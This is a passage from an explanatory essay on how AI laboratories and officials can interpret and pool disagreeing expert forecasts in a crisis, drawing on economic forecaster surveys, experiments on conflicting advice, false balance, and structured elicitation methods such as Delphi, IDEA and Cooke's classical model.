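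If serious harm occurs, the six experts' squared errors average 0.667. The variance of their forecasts is 0.048, so the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.667 − 0.048 = 0.619. If no harm occurs, the experts' squared errors average 0.094, and the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.094 − 0.048 = 0.046. The variance is the same in both cases because it depends only on the forecasts, but the squared error of the mean forecast is more than thirteen times as large if harm occurs.

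If all six had said 21.3 per cent, the variance would be zero, but the squared error of the mean would still be 0.619 if harm occurred and 0.046 if it did not. A wide spread therefore does not prove that the average is bad. The spread does matter to someone who follows a single expert. If harm occurs, an expert picked at random from the divided panel has an average squared error of 0.667, which exceeds the squared error of the mean by exactly the variance.

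Adding an expert who disagrees with the others can make a laboratory's average forecast less accurate, even though the variance has a minus sign in the identity. If a seventh expert says 99 per cent and no harm occurs, the variance more than doubles, to 0.115, but the average squared error rises by more, from 0.094 to 0.220. The squared error of the mean therefore rises from 0.046 to 0.105.

### The part of the error that experts share

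Arithmetic leaves open whether panels that disagree also tend to be wrong. The economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng worked out when to expect this in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010). They split each forecaster's error into a part that all forecasters have in common, such as the effect of a later shock that nobody foresaw, and a private part, such as one person's misreading of the data:

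error of one expert = common part + private part

Assume that the private parts average out to zero, have the same variance, and are independent of each other and of the common part. The variance of one expert's error, which is the total uncertainty, is then the variance of the common part plus the variance of the private part. Next, subtract one expert's forecast from another's. The common part is in both errors, so it cancels, and only the private parts remain. The variance of the forecasts across experts therefore measures the private variance alone. Putting the two steps together gives Lahiri and Sheng's result:

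total uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the common part

The same assumptions also show how far the mean is likely to be from the truth. When a laboratory averages n forecasts, the private parts largely cancel and the common part stays whole:

expected squared error of the mean = variance of the common part + disagreement / n

So disagreement mostly measures the kind of error that averaging removes. With six experts, only a sixth of it remains in the mean.

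Suppose six experts estimate how many days remain before criminals copy an attack. Their estimates have a mean of 20 days and a standard deviation of 3 days, and defenders need 12 days to fix the flaw. These estimates would look the same whether the error that all six experts share is small or large. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 day, the mean will typically be wrong by about 1.6 days, and the defenders will almost certainly finish in time. If it has a standard deviation of 10 days, the mean will typically be wrong by about 10 days, and the criminals will have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting there first, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

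In Lahiri and Sheng's model, the error common to all forecasts comes from shocks that nobody could have predicted. A shared error, such as every expert's reliance on one flawed safety test, also cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another, so it does not widen the spread. The laboratory can look for a flawed test today, but it can only leave a margin for future shocks.

The errors that experts share are likely to be large in a sudden crisis. After a capability surprise, experts have just learned that a belief most of them held was false, and they may hold others like it. They also have few facts to work with, often from a single developer, so their private errors may be small compared with their shared ones. Shared errors also grow with the forecasting horizon, because more can happen in a month than in a day.

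During the 2008 financial crisis, forecasters made errors much larger than their stated uncertainty suggested. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, examined forecasts that economists gave the European Central Bank. In the last quarter of 2008, the mean forecast for euro-area growth one year ahead was 1.2 per cent. The outcome was −5.5 per cent, 6.7 percentage points lower. The average variance of the forecasters' own probability distributions was 0.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points.

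Disagreement rose sharply during the recession, but too late to warn of the largest forecast error. The variance of the one-year growth forecasts had reached 0.61 by the third quarter of 2009, three quarters after the forecast with that error was made. Disagreement later fell back while the forecasters' individual uncertainty stayed high, so anyone using the spread as a warning would also have stopped worrying too early.

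### Surveys that record individual uncertainty

Testing whether disagreement tracks uncertainty requires forecasters who report both a best guess and how unsure they are. Most of the evidence comes from two surveys, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, and a similar one that the European Central Bank has run since 1999. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) explains that participants give a single figure for a variable such as inflation and also assign probabilities to ranges of possible values. The spread of those probabilities measures each forecaster's uncertainty.

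Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, made the first well-known comparison of forecasters' disagreement with their own uncertainty. They used 80 people who had answered at least 12 of the 51 American surveys between late 1968 and mid-1981, and matched 3,378 probability distributions with best guesses by the same people. The forecasts were of annual growth in prices and in national output measured in current dollars. In the table below, "spread" is the standard deviation of the best guesses, and "own uncertainty" is the average standard deviation of the individual distributions, both in percentage points. The correlations show whether the two rose and fell together from year to year.

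| Time to end of forecast year | Output: spread | Output: own uncertainty | Output: correlation | Prices: spread | Prices: own uncertainty | Prices: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 quarters | 0.37 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| 2.5 quarters | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 quarters | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 4.5 quarters | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

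The spread understated the forecasters' own uncertainty in seven of the eight comparisons, by more than half at the shortest horizon. The correlations differ in sign. Four are positive and statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, and the other four could easily be due to chance. Each covers only 10 to 13 years, so Zarnowitz and Lambros did not regard them as conclusive.

They also suggested that forecasters might bunch together when they know least because economists use the same data and models, and many would rather "share in common errors than risk making eccentric errors". The forecasters did share errors. Across the different years and horizons, 38 of the 46 group averages for price growth were too low.

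Lahiri and Sheng tested their result on the American survey, measuring disagreement by the interquartile range, and found that disagreement and uncertainty moved together only in calm periods. This fits their theory, which predicts that disagreement is a better guide to uncertainty when common shocks are small and steady. It also means that the spread of forecasts is least useful in a crisis.

The link is even weaker in the European data. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared the two measures for one-year inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2013. The correlation was essentially zero over the whole period and negative before the financial crisis. Correlations for other variables and horizons were mostly positive but weak.

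Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, extended the period to 2017 and looked at individuals instead of yearly averages. They had about 3,000 responses each for growth, inflation and unemployment, all one year ahead. For each person, they compared the average distance from everyone else's best guess with the interquartile range of that person's own distribution. After allowing for differences between people and between quarters, they found that the distance explained almost none of the variation in the range. A broader measure, which compared whole distributions, explained slightly more. They also examined the years before 2008 and after 2009 separately and found no meaningful link in either period, which casts doubt on the idea that disagreement becomes a good guide once conditions are calm.

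Rich and Tracy also found a reason for the weak link. Some forecasters always give wide distributions and others always give narrow ones, so stated uncertainty depends heavily on the person, while disagreement depends more on the quarter. A laboratory that sees an expert give a very narrow range therefore needs to know whether that expert's ranges are always narrow.

### Why the surveys give different answers

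Part of the conflict comes from the design of the American survey. Its probability questions cover a fixed calendar year, so the horizon shrinks as the year goes on. In a comment below the blog post, the New York Fed economists point out that disagreement and uncertainty both tend to fall between one autumn and the next because less of the year remains unknown. A researcher who combines all four quarters in one series will therefore find that the two move together, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Zarnowitz and Lambros avoided this by comparing only forecasts with the same horizon, which is why they had so few observations. The European survey avoids the problem because it includes questions with a constant one-year horizon.

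The ranges on the American questionnaire have also changed. Clements and colleagues report that inflation forecasters had 15 ranges, each one percentage point wide, until 1981, and then six, each two points wide, until the end of 1991. People who divide their probability among wider ranges can seem less certain even when their beliefs haven't changed.

Another cause is that some researchers measure uncertainty by the width of a distribution that combines all the forecasters' probabilities. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis showed in 2005 that the variance of this combined distribution equals the average individual variance plus the variance of the central forecasts. The second term measures disagreement, so the combined variance will correlate with disagreement regardless of how uncertain the individual forecasters are.

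The result also depends on the period studied. In 2008, Wallis, Gianna Boero and Jeremy Smith found little connection between disagreement and uncertainty in a Bank of England survey. When they added the financial crisis years, they found a strong positive correlation, mostly because of a few observations from the start of the crisis. They concluded that only large swings in disagreement are informative about uncertainty. This is the best evidence that a sudden jump in the spread deserves attention, although it comes from a single crisis.

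The evidence against using the spread as a measure of uncertainty is fairly strong, but less independent than the number of studies suggests. Rich and Tracy co-wrote the New York Fed's summary and the review of surveys as well as their own papers, and much of the evidence comes from one European panel. The questionnaire also failed in early 2009, when its lowest range for growth was "−1% or less" and many forecasters put most of their probability there. This made them look very sure, although they may have been unsure whether to expect a bad recession or a catastrophic one. Rich and Tracy had to leave those answers out.

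### Spread and error

These comparisons all concern how unsure forecasters say they are. Someone who has to act on a forecast cares more about how wrong it will be, and the two can be quite different, as they were in 2008.

Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, looked at errors directly, again with the European survey. People whose forecasts were further from everyone else's were less accurate on average, but the effect was small. They also revised their forecasts by more in the next survey. Forecasters' stated uncertainty did not predict the accuracy of their best guesses. Most of the variation in accuracy came from the quarter in which they made the forecast, because some quarters were hard for everybody. A laboratory could take these results as a mild reason to doubt a lone dissenter, but not to ignore one.

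*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, October 2026) examined 928 AI forecasts of price changes over about three months, for 232 shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets. AI systems made each forecast under seven "frameworks", which were sets of instructions to reason from a particular point of view, with labels such as Sherlock Holmes and the investor Michael Burry. Ramdowar averaged the seven forecasts, sorted the results into quarters by how much the seven disagreed, measured by standard deviation, and compared them with a forecast that every price would stay the same. The errors are average absolute errors in percentage points.

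| Disagreement among frameworks | Error of their average | Error of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

As disagreement increases, the error in the first column of errors doubles, but the error of the no-change forecast, which does not use the frameworks at all, rises almost as much. The frameworks disagreed most about assets with volatile prices, which are hard for any method to forecast. Their agreement was a sign that a question was easy, but no clear evidence that they had any special insight into it. Over all 928 outcomes, their average error was 15.15 points, compared with 14.99 for assuming no change.

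Low past volatility, which anyone can look up, was also a sign that an asset was easier to forecast. The average error was 7.97 points in the quarter of assets with the steadiest recent prices, compared with 10.31 in the quarter with the least disagreement. But almost all of that advantage came from the first of the four batches of forecasts.

Ramdowar also checked whether the frameworks were more often right about the direction of a price when at least six of the seven agreed on it. When they did, they were right 53 per cent of the time. When fewer agreed, the direction of the average forecast was right only 44 per cent of the time, but the direction that most frameworks predicted was right 54 per cent of the time. Agreement therefore seemed to predict accuracy when the forecasts were averaged, but not when the majority direction was used.

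Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform and has a commercial interest in it. This is less worrying than usual because the results are unflattering to the product. All seven frameworks ran on Google's Gemini models, so they could easily share errors, and a panel of different models might behave differently. The four forecasting periods overlapped, so one market movement could affect several of them. The test also had limited power to find a difference, because half of the average forecasts were for a change of less than about 3.2 points, and a forecast close to zero must have almost the same error as one of exactly zero.

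Even so, the comparison with a no-change forecast is worth copying. Before treating disagreement as a sign that a panel is unreliable, a laboratory can ask whether the question would be hard for anyone. If it would, replacing the experts won't help, but the spread can still be useful because a decision-maker needs to know that the question is hard. Investors can look up volatility, but a new AI ability has no price history, so the spread may be one of the few available clues to how hard the question is.

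### From quarterly surveys to one emergency

The identity is true of any set of numbers, so it applies in an AI emergency. Lahiri and Sheng's result also applies if its assumptions are roughly right, but the laboratory cannot calculate the second term, the variance of common shocks. Economists can estimate it from decades of errors on the same question. A laboratory has no such record for an ability that experts learned about yesterday, so it has to choose a margin by judgement. In the example of the copied attack, it might plan for criminals to arrive in 10 days instead of 20, even though the experts' estimates are only a few days apart.

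A laboratory that assembles six experts for the first time also has no normal level of disagreement to compare with, so it cannot know whether a range of 1 to 60 per cent is unusually wide or whether these six always disagree that much. Economists can tell that a spread is unusual because the same panel answers the same questions every quarter. The laboratory could learn what is normal by putting similar questions to a standing panel every month. This would also show which experts always give narrow ranges, and it would stop the laboratory from changing the spread by inviting different experts.

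The economists in these surveys forecast quantities, while the laboratory asked for the probability of one event. If the true chance of harm were 21.3 per cent, a forecaster who knew this would still have an expected squared error of 0.168, because the event either happens or it does not. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. The spread of small probabilities can also mislead. If three experts say 0.1 per cent and three say 1 per cent, the standard deviation is less than half a percentage point, although one group considers the danger ten times as likely. Both groups would reach the same decision if the threshold for acting were 15 per cent, but they would reach opposite decisions if it were 0.5 per cent, which might be reasonable for a catastrophe.

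Questions about quantities avoid some of these problems. The laboratory could ask how many days it will take someone to copy the attack, or how many of 1,000 test networks the model can enter, and request a range along with each best guess. The form should leave room for extreme answers, to avoid the mistake made in early 2009.

If the experts' estimates are close together, the laboratory can then check what they have in common by asking each expert which piece of evidence would change their estimate most if it were wrong. If all six name the same pre-release test, the laboratory should repeat that test by another method before relying on their agreement.

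## Experiments on people who receive conflicting expert advice

Even if a laboratory pools its forecasts well, someone still has to listen to the experts and decide what to do. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people react to expert disagreement itself, separately from how they react to the risk the experts describe.

In most of these experiments, participants receive estimates of the same risk from two experts. Some participants learn that both experts put the chance of a loss between 0.5 and 2 per cent. Others learn that one expert is sure it is 0.5 per cent and the other is sure it is 2 per cent. The extreme figures and their average are the same in both cases, so any difference in what participants choose should come from the disagreement. Researchers call the first case "imprecision", because each expert is uncertain, and the second "conflict", because the experts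 are certain but disagree. Some studies add a control case in which both experts give the same single figure.

### Aversion to conflict

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, reported three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources who agreed to two sources who contradicted each other, and considered the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect that a source is unreliable, and that it forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept a range that both sources give without disagreeing with either.

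This preference was strong when the outcome was good, such as winning something. When the outcome was bad, participants split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer conflict. An AI emergency involves bad outcomes, so a laboratory should not assume that its managers will avoid a divided panel. They may still trust the experts less, because experts who disagreed lost a similar amount of credibility whether the outcome was good or bad.

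Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, repeated the comparison with 100 adults in the United States and Britain. Two bloggers estimated the chance that a medicine, a gamble, a share or a pair of headphones would turn out well. Either both gave a range of 30 to 70 per cent, or one said 30 and the other 70. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed and 24 when they disagreed. On average, participants found the agreed range as attractive as a precise 45 per cent chance of success, and the conflicting estimates as attractive as a precise 38 per cent chance.

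In a further experiment with 195 people, Zhu and colleagues described some of the sources as doctors. Two doctors who contradicted each other scored 51 for credibility, about the same as two sources in the control group who agreed (49). However, 36 per cent of participants did not trust the conflicting sources any less. In a third experiment, offsetting the loss of credibility made the conflict less damaging. A laboratory might achieve something similar by explaining why its experts disagree, for instance by saying that only one of them has seen the logs.

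People may mind conflicting advice mostly when they can compare it with agreement. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025), in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, offered participants a choice between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. It made no difference whether the uncertainty came from a range of 25 to 75 per cent or from one source saying 25 and another 75. When participants had to choose between the two kinds of uncertainty, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. A minister in a crisis normally has only a divided panel to consult, with no agreeing panel for comparison, so the separate choices are the closer model. But comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because each person in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment saw only one kind of information and responses to the two kinds still differed. Those participants also rated the sources' credibility,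 which may have drawn their attention to the disagreement.

### How insurers priced disagreement

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 staff of US insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to imagine working for a company that covered 1,000 homes, where severe damage to a home would lead to a $100,000 claim. In this scenario, two risk-modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of that damage. Each participant priced one fire, one flood and one hurricane case, each with a different kind of information. The table gives the average minimum premium for one year, before administrative costs. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

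| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% | Conflict compared with imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 | −8% |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 | +9% |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 | +14% |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 | +5% |

Across all three hazards, the insurers charged slightly more for conflict than for imprecision, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The increases for floods and hurricanes were not statistically significant. The only significant difference was for fire, where the insurers charged less for conflict. The study had only 25 to 29 answers for each combination of hazard and type of information, so it could have missed a moderate effect. For example, the premium for a 20-year flood contract was 30 per cent higher under conflict than under imprecision, and even that difference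 was not significant.

The insurers charged 25 per cent more for imprecision and 30 per cent more for conflict than for a known risk of 1 per cent. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike uncertainty about probabilities, but part of the increase has a simpler explanation. The known risk of 1 per cent is the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 per cent, but their ordinary mean is 1.25 per cent. An insurer who used the ordinary mean would charge 25 per cent more even without disliking uncertainty.

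The researchers tried to allow for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the ordinary mean, $1,250. With the correct figure, insurers charged an average of $632 above the expected loss for the known risk, $857 for imprecision and $823 for conflict. Some extra caution remains, though less than the study reports. The median premiums suggest more caution. They were $1,000 for the known risk, $1,500 for imprecision and $1,925 for conflict, so about half of the insurers who faced a conflict charged nearly as much as if the more pessimistic firm were right, or more.

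Insurers' opinions of the firms also depended on the hazard. For fire, every insurer considered the firms competent when both said 1 per cent. That share fell to 79 per cent when the firms agreed on a range and 60 per cent when they contradicted each other. For hurricanes, the corresponding shares were 66, 80 and 69 per cent. When both firms said 1 per cent for a hurricane, 52 per cent of insurers found something unusual about the estimates, compared with 15 per cent for fire. Insurers have large records of house fires, so they can reasonably expect two competent firms to agree. Hurricane estimates depend on the choice of climate model, so precise agreement can look suspicious.

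An unexpected AI capability resembles a hurricane more than a house fire because it has no long record of losses, so experienced officials might forgive experts for disagreeing about it. The fire results also suggest that distrust does not always make people more cautious. Insurers had the least confidence in the firms that contradicted each other about fire, yet charged less than when the firms agreed on a range. Perhaps they relied on their own knowledge of fires rather than the firms' estimates.

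### Experts who sound certain

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found a much larger difference between conflict and imprecision, in favour of conflict. In their first experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris chose repeatedly between a risk of losing €1,000 and a smaller certain loss, which a computer adjusted until each student found the two about equally unattractive.

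When both experts put the risk at exactly 10 per cent, the students considered it as bad as losing €146 for certain. When both gave a range of 0 to 20 per cent, the figure rose to €221. When one expert said 0 and the other said 20, it was €102. Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who was certain that no loss would occur. When one expert said 80 per cent and the other said 100, the students treated the loss as more likely than when both gave a range of 80 to 100.

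This pattern is hard to reconcile with Smithson's finding that people preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely. The pattern here may depend on one expert claiming certainty. The modelling firms in the insurer study disagreed about whether a rare loss was four times as likely, but neither ruled it out.

A second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, gave weaker support for this explanation. The researchers asked 61 of them directly how likely the loss was. When one expert said 80 per cent and the other 100, the average answer was 91 per cent, barely above the midpoint of 90. When the experts said 0 and 20, the answers did not differ reliably from the midpoint of 10 per cent. But the students' choices again implied that they saw a low risk as worse under imprecision than under conflict.

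If people do give extra weight to certainty, experts have a reason to exaggerate it. Baillon and colleagues recommend rewarding advisers in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. A laboratory that regularly consults the same experts could do this by scoring their forecasts with squared error, which heavily penalises false certainty.

### What audiences infer from two opposing voices

Journalists often interview one expert from each side of a debate, which can make experts seem evenly divided when most of them agree. Critics call this false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads people who also know exactly how many experts are on each side.

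One of Koehler's studies used statements that a panel of leading US economists had already judged. Ninety-three per cent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2 per cent disagreed. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 per cent disagreed. Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw the percentages for one statement. Some also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and knew that Koehler had chosen the comments to represent each side.

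Reading the two comments made people perceive less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted. It also made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the statements that divided the economists. Participants saw the agreement as a stronger basis for policy when the supporter's comment came first (3.25 out of 5) than when the opponent's did (2.87).

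Koehler also asked people to estimate films' overall scores from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read the most positive and most negative reviews were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was roughly twice as large when they had to rate each review first, which ensured they read it. An official who listens closely to two advisers in a meeting may therefore be more affected than someone skimming a newspaper. In the same experiment, people who read two typical reviews perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the counts. Two moderate spokespeople can therefore make a panel seem more united than it is.

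In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views lowered the perceived consensus even when participants also read the consensus view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. However, Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that a statement about the broader consensus reduced the weight people gave to the contrarians. Koehler's results suggest that such information may not completely remove the distortion.

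Accurate information about a small minority of dissenting experts can also reduce support for action. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans in which even modest scientific dissent made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who learned nothing about the debate, apparently because they assumed that almost all scientists agreed. If so, the people who learned of the dissent were partly correcting a mistaken belief, which is reasonable, and hiding the dissent would be a poor remedy.

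Telling people that experts agree can increase their support for public action. *The Gateway Belief Model*, an experiment with 6,301 Americans, supported the theory that people who come to see more scientific consensus change their attitudes and then their support for public action. A government that restricts an AI system on the advice of a nearly unanimous panel could therefore lose public support if broadcasters give the lone dissenter half the airtime. The government would do better to publish how many experts agreed, along with the dissenter's reasons, than to let people assume that everyone did.

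### Students, insurers and officials

Neither the students nor the insurers faced a real loss. Baillon and colleagues paid each student a fixed fee, set no time limit, and encouraged careful thought. The insurers' questionnaire took about 15 minutes, and nobody had to sell a policy at the price they named. None of these experiments was about AI, and none put officials under the pressure of an emergency. Such pressure might lead people to rely more on whoever sounds certain, or to defer to a prepared rule.

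The insurers are the closest match to officials, but they could respond to slightly more uncertainty by raising the price slightly, while a laboratory may have to choose between leaving access open and closing it. There was also no correct premium, so the study shows how insurers reacted but not whether they reacted well.

Participants also had to take the experts' estimates as given. They could not ask which documents each expert had read, or wait three days for a test. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would use a disagreement between experts to decide what to find out first, which is the response the theory most clearly supports.

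### The whole panel or two spokespeople

The case for showing a decision-maker the whole distribution is strongest when one expert disagrees with many. If five experts put a risk near 1 per cent and one puts it at 60, a meeting with one speaker from each side will probably make the panel seem more divided than it is. If the panel is evenly split, like the laboratory's six experts, Koehler's results suggest that hearing two speakers will be less misleading. But a minister who hears only from the experts who said 1 and 60 per cent still would not learn that others said 5 and 20.

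Spokespeople can explain the reason for each estimate, which a table of numbers leaves out. Those reasons can show whether the experts in the majority reached their views independently. An official should therefore see every estimate, with a note of the evidence behind it, before hearing anyone argue. If the experts then explain the largest gap between estimates in written statements placed side by side, neither side has the advantage of speaking first.

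It may also help to ask the official how many of 20 similar experts would agree with the majority. The question takes seconds, though the evidence for it is thin. It was the only one of Koehler's three measures of perceived agreement on which the two comments by themselves had no statistically significant distorting effect.

### Averaging before the decision-maker sees the split

An adviser could avoid many of these reactions by giving the decision-maker only a pooled forecast. The decision-maker then couldn't hold the disagreement against the experts or give extra weight to whoever sounded certain. A fixed formula would also combine forecasts the same way in every crisis, whereas the insurers reacted differently to the same numbers depending on whether the numbers described a fire or a hurricane.

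The insurer study also shows the danger of hiding disagreement. Suppose an adviser receives estimates of 0.5 and 2 per cent, takes the geometric mean and reports a risk of 1 per cent as if it were well established. Insurers who received that figure charged a median of $1,000, compared with $1,925 for those who saw the conflicting estimates. The adviser would have nearly halved the typical premium by leaving out the disagreement. Reporting the ordinary mean of 1.25 per cent would narrow the gap, but the insurer still wouldn't know that one firm's estimate was four times the other's.

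A decision-maker can receive both the pooled forecast and the individual estimates. The pooled forecast gives a starting point that a confident speaker cannot shift, and the individual estimates show where to look for an explanation of the disagreement. In the Paris experiment, experts gave estimates of 0 and 20 per cent, which average 10 per cent. During an AI incident, the expert who says 0 might know that engineers have already disconnected the agent from the network. An official who sees only the average has no reason to phone the engineers, who could settle the matter.

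## Structured elicitation: methods, record and speed

Structured elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine experts' estimates, giving a laboratory both a pooled forecast and the individual estimates behind it. A conference call, by contrast, favours whoever speaks first or sounds most certain. The best-known procedures are Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model. Researchers usually run them over weeks or months, so a laboratory with three days has to know which parts it can keep.

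### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them the same questionnaire, and they answer separately and give reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers, for a set number of rounds. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change an answer without embarrassment.

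Delphi's inventors wanted the rounds to end in consensus. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and that improving accuracy seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers. Consensus can also make it harder for a laboratory to choose what to test. If three worried experts move towards three calm ones because they are tired of being outliers, the laboratory can no longer see the question that divided them.

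A variant called Policy Delphi aims to map disagreement rather than reach consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used it in 2024 to ask European specialists about AI regulation (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people; 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. The experts largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than technical wording in keeping AI law up to date. They also thought some of the policies they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were unlikely to happen.

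The IDEA method, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets experts talk to each other. Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The experts then see everyone's answers and discuss the differences, online or in person, with a facilitator moderating. Afterwards each makes a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines these estimates mathematically, often by averaging. The experts don't have to agree, so any remaining disagreement stays on record.

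To estimate a probability, an expert using the IDEA protocol gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For a quantity, such as the number of days until criminals copy an attack, the expert also says how likely the true value is to fall between these low and high values.

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions about political, economic and military events. After discussion, most participants had smaller average errors and gave narrower ranges. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Participants who commented more and shared more sources also had smaller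 errors, but they may have been better forecasters to begin with. The researchers found no reliable link between how sure participants were and how accurate they were, so a narrow range was not a sign of skill.

### How Cooke's model scores an expert

Roger Cooke, a mathematician associated with Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s to find out which experts' stated certainty deserves trust. Scientists have since used it on nuclear safety, food poisoning and the Montserrat volcano. Besides the questions under study, experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field, to which the organisers already know the answers or soon will. For each question, they give a best guess and a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true answer.

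Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the two scores that follow. The first, statistical accuracy, checks whether the ranges are honest. If they are, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the range, 45 per cent between its lower end and the best guess, 45 per cent between the best guess and its upper end, and 5 per cent above it. Call these expected shares p and the shares that occur s. With N questions, the analyst adds up the four intervals:

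r = 2N × sum of [ s × ln(s / p) ]

The value of r is zero when the shares match their expected values exactly, and it grows as they move away from them. The score is the probability that an expert with well-calibrated ranges would get an r at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a standard table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a scale of possible answers for each question and works out w, the share of that scale that each interval covers:

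informativeness = sum of [ p × ln(p / w) ]

The true answer plays no part in this score. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

Suppose three security experts answer ten calibration questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, they all give the same best guess every time, in the middle of a fixed scale, and differ only in the widths of their ranges. The third column shows how many true answers fell below each expert's range, in its lower half, in its upper half and above it.

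| Expert | Width of range, as share of scale | Where the ten true answers fell | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 63.6% |
| Moderate | 40% | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 36.0% |
| Confident | 20% | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.4% |

The confident expert claimed to be 90 per cent sure and was right four times out of ten. This expert was three times as informative as the cautious one, but that cannot make up for a statistical accuracy score more than 400 times lower. Cooke designed the scores so that accuracy would outweigh informativeness in this way. Many analysts also give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off, such as 0.05.

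If the cautious, moderate and confident experts put the probability of serious harm within 30 days at 20, 16 and 1 per cent, the pooled forecast is 12.3 per cent with equal weights and 18.5 per cent with Cooke's weights. A laboratory with a decision threshold of 15 per cent would restrict access under Cooke's weights but leave it open under equal weights.

The example also shows how much luck affects the scores. The cautious and moderate experts differ in where only one of ten answers fell, yet one scores 0.83 and the other 0.31. Even a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would contain seven or fewer of ten answers about 7 per cent of the time. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because more questions would burden them.

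### What the weights gain

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, so overconfidence like that in the example, or some other serious mismatch between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, is common among people chosen for their expertise.

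The researchers compared three ways of getting one prediction from a panel. The simplest is to average the experts' best guesses. The second pools the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights and takes the median. The third does the same but weights the experts by performance. The errors of the simple average were typically 1.46 times as large as those of the second method and 1.65 times as large as those of the third. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46 and 65 per cent, and in places as reductions in error of that size, but the actual reductions are about 32 and 39 per cent.

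Most of the gain therefore comes from asking for ranges and pooling them properly, which needs no calibration questions. Performance weights add less, since errors were only about 13 per cent larger with equal weights.

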